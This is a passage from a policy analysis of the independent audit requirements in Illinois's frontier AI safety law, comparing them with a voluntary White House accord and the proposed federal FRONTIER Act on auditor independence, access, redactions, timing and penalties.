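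| Access | "All materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Whether the auditor may query models or interview staff | The contract |
| Security limits | The developer may restrict notes and copying, require on-site review and impose confidentiality | When such limits start to obstruct the audit | The developer, or a court after a dispute |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other | Whether consulting work or donations count | The two parties, unless the attorney general objects |
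| Fees | Neither payment nor its amount may depend on the results | Whether the developer can drop an auditor it dislikes | The developer |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring experts in frontier model safety | Who judges the competence | The developer |
| Method | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards | The auditor, perhaps with help from professional bodies |
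| Report | Seven items, including compliance, material deviations, methods, staff and conflicts of interest | A standard format and a statement of how sure the auditor is | The auditor |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receipt | When the audit must finish, and who reviews the redactions | The developer |

### What the audit covers

The auditor must check compliance with all of section 10, which requires more than having a framework. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This duty covers models that only staff use, such as those involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

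Other parts of the Act fall outside the audit. For example, section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, so an auditor can check whether staff followed that procedure. But the auditor has no duty to check whether the developer reported the incident to the state on time.

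The framework covers only catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It must address ten subjects, such as the security of model weights and the use of outside testers, but the company decides how much to promise on each. Because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

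The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose its framework requires an outside test before every release. In June the company releases a model without this test, and in July it changes the framework to require one only "where appropriate". An auditor should judge the release by the rule in force in June, but the Act does not specify this.

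The assessment of internal controls could be more revealing. The auditor must examine whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out these duties and given them real authority. Even a company with a vague framework could do badly on this assessment, for example if its head of safety had no power to delay a release.

### What the auditor can see

The right to see unredacted documents is an advance, because evaluators such as METR have had to rely on companies' goodwill to get them. But "materials" might not include the model itself or conversations with engineers. An auditor could hardly judge whether the head of safety has real authority without asking whether managers have ever overruled that person. Auditors should therefore write interviews and model access into their contracts.

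The permitted security limits resemble the reading rooms that other industries use, and most are reasonable, but the Act does not require them to be proportionate. Under a complete ban on notes, an auditor would have to compare hundreds of test results from memory and would leave no working papers for anyone to inspect later, as the PCAOB inspects those from financial audits. The developer could keep the auditor's papers sealed on its own premises, but it only has to keep the unredacted final report.

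A developer that withholds evidence necessary for the audit breaks section 10, and the auditor can report this as a deviation. But the Act's list of penalties does not mention refusing access, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without that evidence was not the audit the Act requires. The Act also has no rule on what happens if the auditor declines to give an opinion.

### Who may do the audit

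The ban on financial interests clearly excludes an audit firm that owns shares in the developer or in which the developer has invested. The Illinois General Assembly did not define the term, and on a narrow reading it covers little else. Arthur Andersen depended on Enron without needing shares in it, and the Illinois wording might have allowed both its $27 million of non-audit work and its advice on deals that it later audited.

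The imaginary 20-person evaluator, which earned a quarter of its income from one developer and employed someone with shares in that developer, would probably pass too. The ban appears to cover the organisation but not its staff, whose conflicts the auditor only has to disclose in the report. A court could read "financial interest" broadly enough to include large consulting contracts, but this will remain uncertain until someone brings a case.

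The rule on fees stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still switch auditors the next year, or even halfway through an audit. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, so a developer that dismisses an auditor over an unfavorable draft may never have a report to publish. Confidentiality terms could also keep the auditor silent. Illinois could close this gap by copying the federal rule that makes public companies announce a change of auditor.

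The Act requires an auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety, but it does not expressly require those experts to work on the audit. The report must list everyone who took part, so readers may be able to check whether they did. No accreditation body has to approve the auditor, so the developer decides whether the firm auditing it is competent.

### Is compliance possible?

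NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that developers could not comply with the mandate. The Act's wording gives this objection some support, because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but names none. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing advanced AI that were detailed enough to use.

The objection is weaker if one distinguishes auditing standards from audit criteria. Auditing standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and report the result, and accountants already have standards for checking whether a company has complied with a law. Audit criteria are the requirements the auditor checks the company against, which here are section 10 and the company's framework. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised even if there is no settled view of how safe a model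 should be.

The difficulty lies in judgements such as whether internal controls are good enough. Two competent auditors could disagree, and a developer could not know in advance whose view the attorney general would accept.

Professional bodies may supply some of the missing standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The service combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. An auditor could use the same combination of methods to check whether a developer follows a framework on catastrophic risk, though a certificate for AI agents does not itself show this.

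Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator who sponsored the law, makes a more general case for it in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. She argues that the state should put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, and that clear expectations would let Illinois lead the country. This is a reason to act early, but it does not show that companies can comply.

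The companies' own behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with a very similar audit clause, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Six leading companies have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors a year before Illinois requires it. They may still find the Illinois terms burdensome, but they evidently think outside audits are possible.

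A modest amendment would address most of NetChoice's remaining objection. Illinois could publish a list of acceptable auditing standards and treat a developer as compliant if its auditor followed one of them.

### What the public and the state receive

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test, before each release, whether the model could help someone with biological weapons. In 2028 an auditor finds that the developer released two of eight models without this test, and delivers its report on 1 September. By 1 October the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act.

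The developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. If it redacts the names of the two models as trade secrets, the attorney general learns that the developer broke its framework but not which products are affected.

The state can ask for the report, but the Act entitles it only to a redacted version. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports, perhaps through lawsuits or because a company volunteers them. Because competitors could not request these reports, an amendment giving the attorney general an automatic right to the full text would be fairly safe.

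The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. A developer could break the law by summarizing an audit that found two missing tests as "full compliance". But the auditor has no right to correct the summary, and the attorney general may not notice the error if the relevant passage is missing from the state's copy.

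A bad audit can lead to a penalty, unlike a low impact ratio under New York City's hiring law. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. An AAL-2 audit also starts at roughly $1 million, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it had saved. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. For the largest companies, bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

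### Audits before auditors have a list

The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act takes effect a year earlier. California must publish its criteria for designating independent verification organizations by 1 January 2028, but does not have to designate any by then. California's compulsory register of auditors is due a year later.

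Developers will therefore probably choose their first Illinois auditors without help from either list. The delay to the register matters less, because auditors will not have to pass a test to join it. A California designation would be more informative, and Illinois could accept it as evidence of competence once some auditors have one.

The public may not see useful reports until 2029. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost nothing to check, because the framework would be only days old. The state agency's first yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act, is due by 1 January 2029. That may be too early for the agency to learn from the first round of audits.

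### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Under its main terms, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is to set up internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside assessment and an independent board committee that receives the results.

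An "independent external auditor or evaluator" must assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it designs a filter to block 80 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks and the filter blocks 82 per cent, the auditor can report that the control works, even if most experts would consider 80 per cent far too low.

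The companies set dates for these steps on 3 December. They agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor may therefore start a month before there are standards to check. It could use the time to plan, but if it helps write the standards, it will be reviewing its own work. Stan adds that the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January to review compliance, though an auditor hired on 31 December would be unlikely to have much to report by then.

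The most detailed criticism of the assessment terms comes from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that offers accredited AI assurance. Desai points out that the accord does not define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work. Schellman would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but Desai's description of the gaps is accurate.

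Commentators who don't sell audits have raised broader points. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions of AI governance unanswered. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. It wanted audits to be compulsory and independent.

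Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord's text also leaves open turning its steps into law later. For now, a company that breaks its promise faces political pressure but no fine. The Illinois Act's ban on misleading statements could help a little once the Act takes effect in January 2027. The state attorney general might then be able to sue a large developer that misrepresented what its accord auditor had found about catastrophic risk.

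The accord is voluntary, so it is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits at least as strict in substance.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress does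 not appear to have passed the FRONTIER Act. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside checking. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks. The audit clause has almost the same competence test and ban on financial interests as the Illinois one, but it refers to accepted auditing "approaches" and "methods" instead of standards. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

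| Question | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Companies that signed | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| What does the outsider check? | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Whether the company follows its framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
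| Who may do it? | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | An IVO with a federal licence |
| Who hires the outsider? | The company | The company | The company |
| Who sees the result? | A committee of the board | The public, federal officials and participating state attorneys general, all with redactions | At least the federal official who licenses IVOs |
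| What is the penalty? | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The bill would fill several gaps in the Illinois law. A federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could no longer write whatever they liked. The spending test would cover a developer that had built a powerful model but earned little from it. The penalty for an audit 180 days late could reach $180 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the official could only raise the coverage thresholds, and so could not bring in smaller developers whose models turned out to be dangerous.

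An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder than checking compliance. Suppose a model might speed up medical research but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of 100 lives. The IVO would have to estimate both the risk and the value of the research, and no agreed method exists for either.

The licensing terms would partly counteract an IVO's temptation to be lenient. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It would therefore have a reason to report every serious doubt. It would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily restrict the model, according to the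 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events, so oversight would begin too late. The point about records also applies to Illinois, because an auditor who arrives in November can check a June decision much more reliably if staff wrote down their reasons in June.

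The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, for instance, federal audits would begin a year later, two months after the Illinois start date. Giving up state audit rules for federal ones might be worthwhile if Congress kept the bill's audit terms intact. If Congress weakened them but kept the ban on state rules, the country could end up with less auditing than Illinois requires on its own. The coalition whose letter ARI published opposes such a trade and wants states to be free to go beyond a federal minimum.

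### Ten questions for any audit rule

| Question | Answer for Illinois |
|---|---|
| Does the audit cover the whole company, including models that only staff use? | Mostly. It covers internal use, but only for catastrophic risks. |
| Would a company with weak safety promises fail? | Probably not. The framework must address ten subjects, but the company decides what to promise. |
| Must the auditor state how sure the conclusion is and when it expires? | No. The audit is yearly, and a new model or an incident does not trigger another. |
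| Can the auditor test models, interview staff and report a refusal? | Partly. The auditor can see documents and report refusals, but the Act does not mention tests or interviews. |
| Does the rule remove ties other than shareholdings? | Only result-dependent fees, for certain. It does not expressly ban consulting, self-review or job offers. |
| Can the company choose and dismiss its auditor? | Yes, and it does not have to announce a dismissal. |
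| Does anyone outside the company test the auditor's competence? | No. |
| Does a public authority receive the full report? | Not automatically. The company sends the state a redacted copy. |
| Does anyone inspect the audit afterwards and punish bad work? | No. The Act's penalties apply to developers, not auditors. |
| Would a bad result cost the company enough to change its behaviour? | Doubtful for the largest companies, since a first violation costs at most $1 million. |
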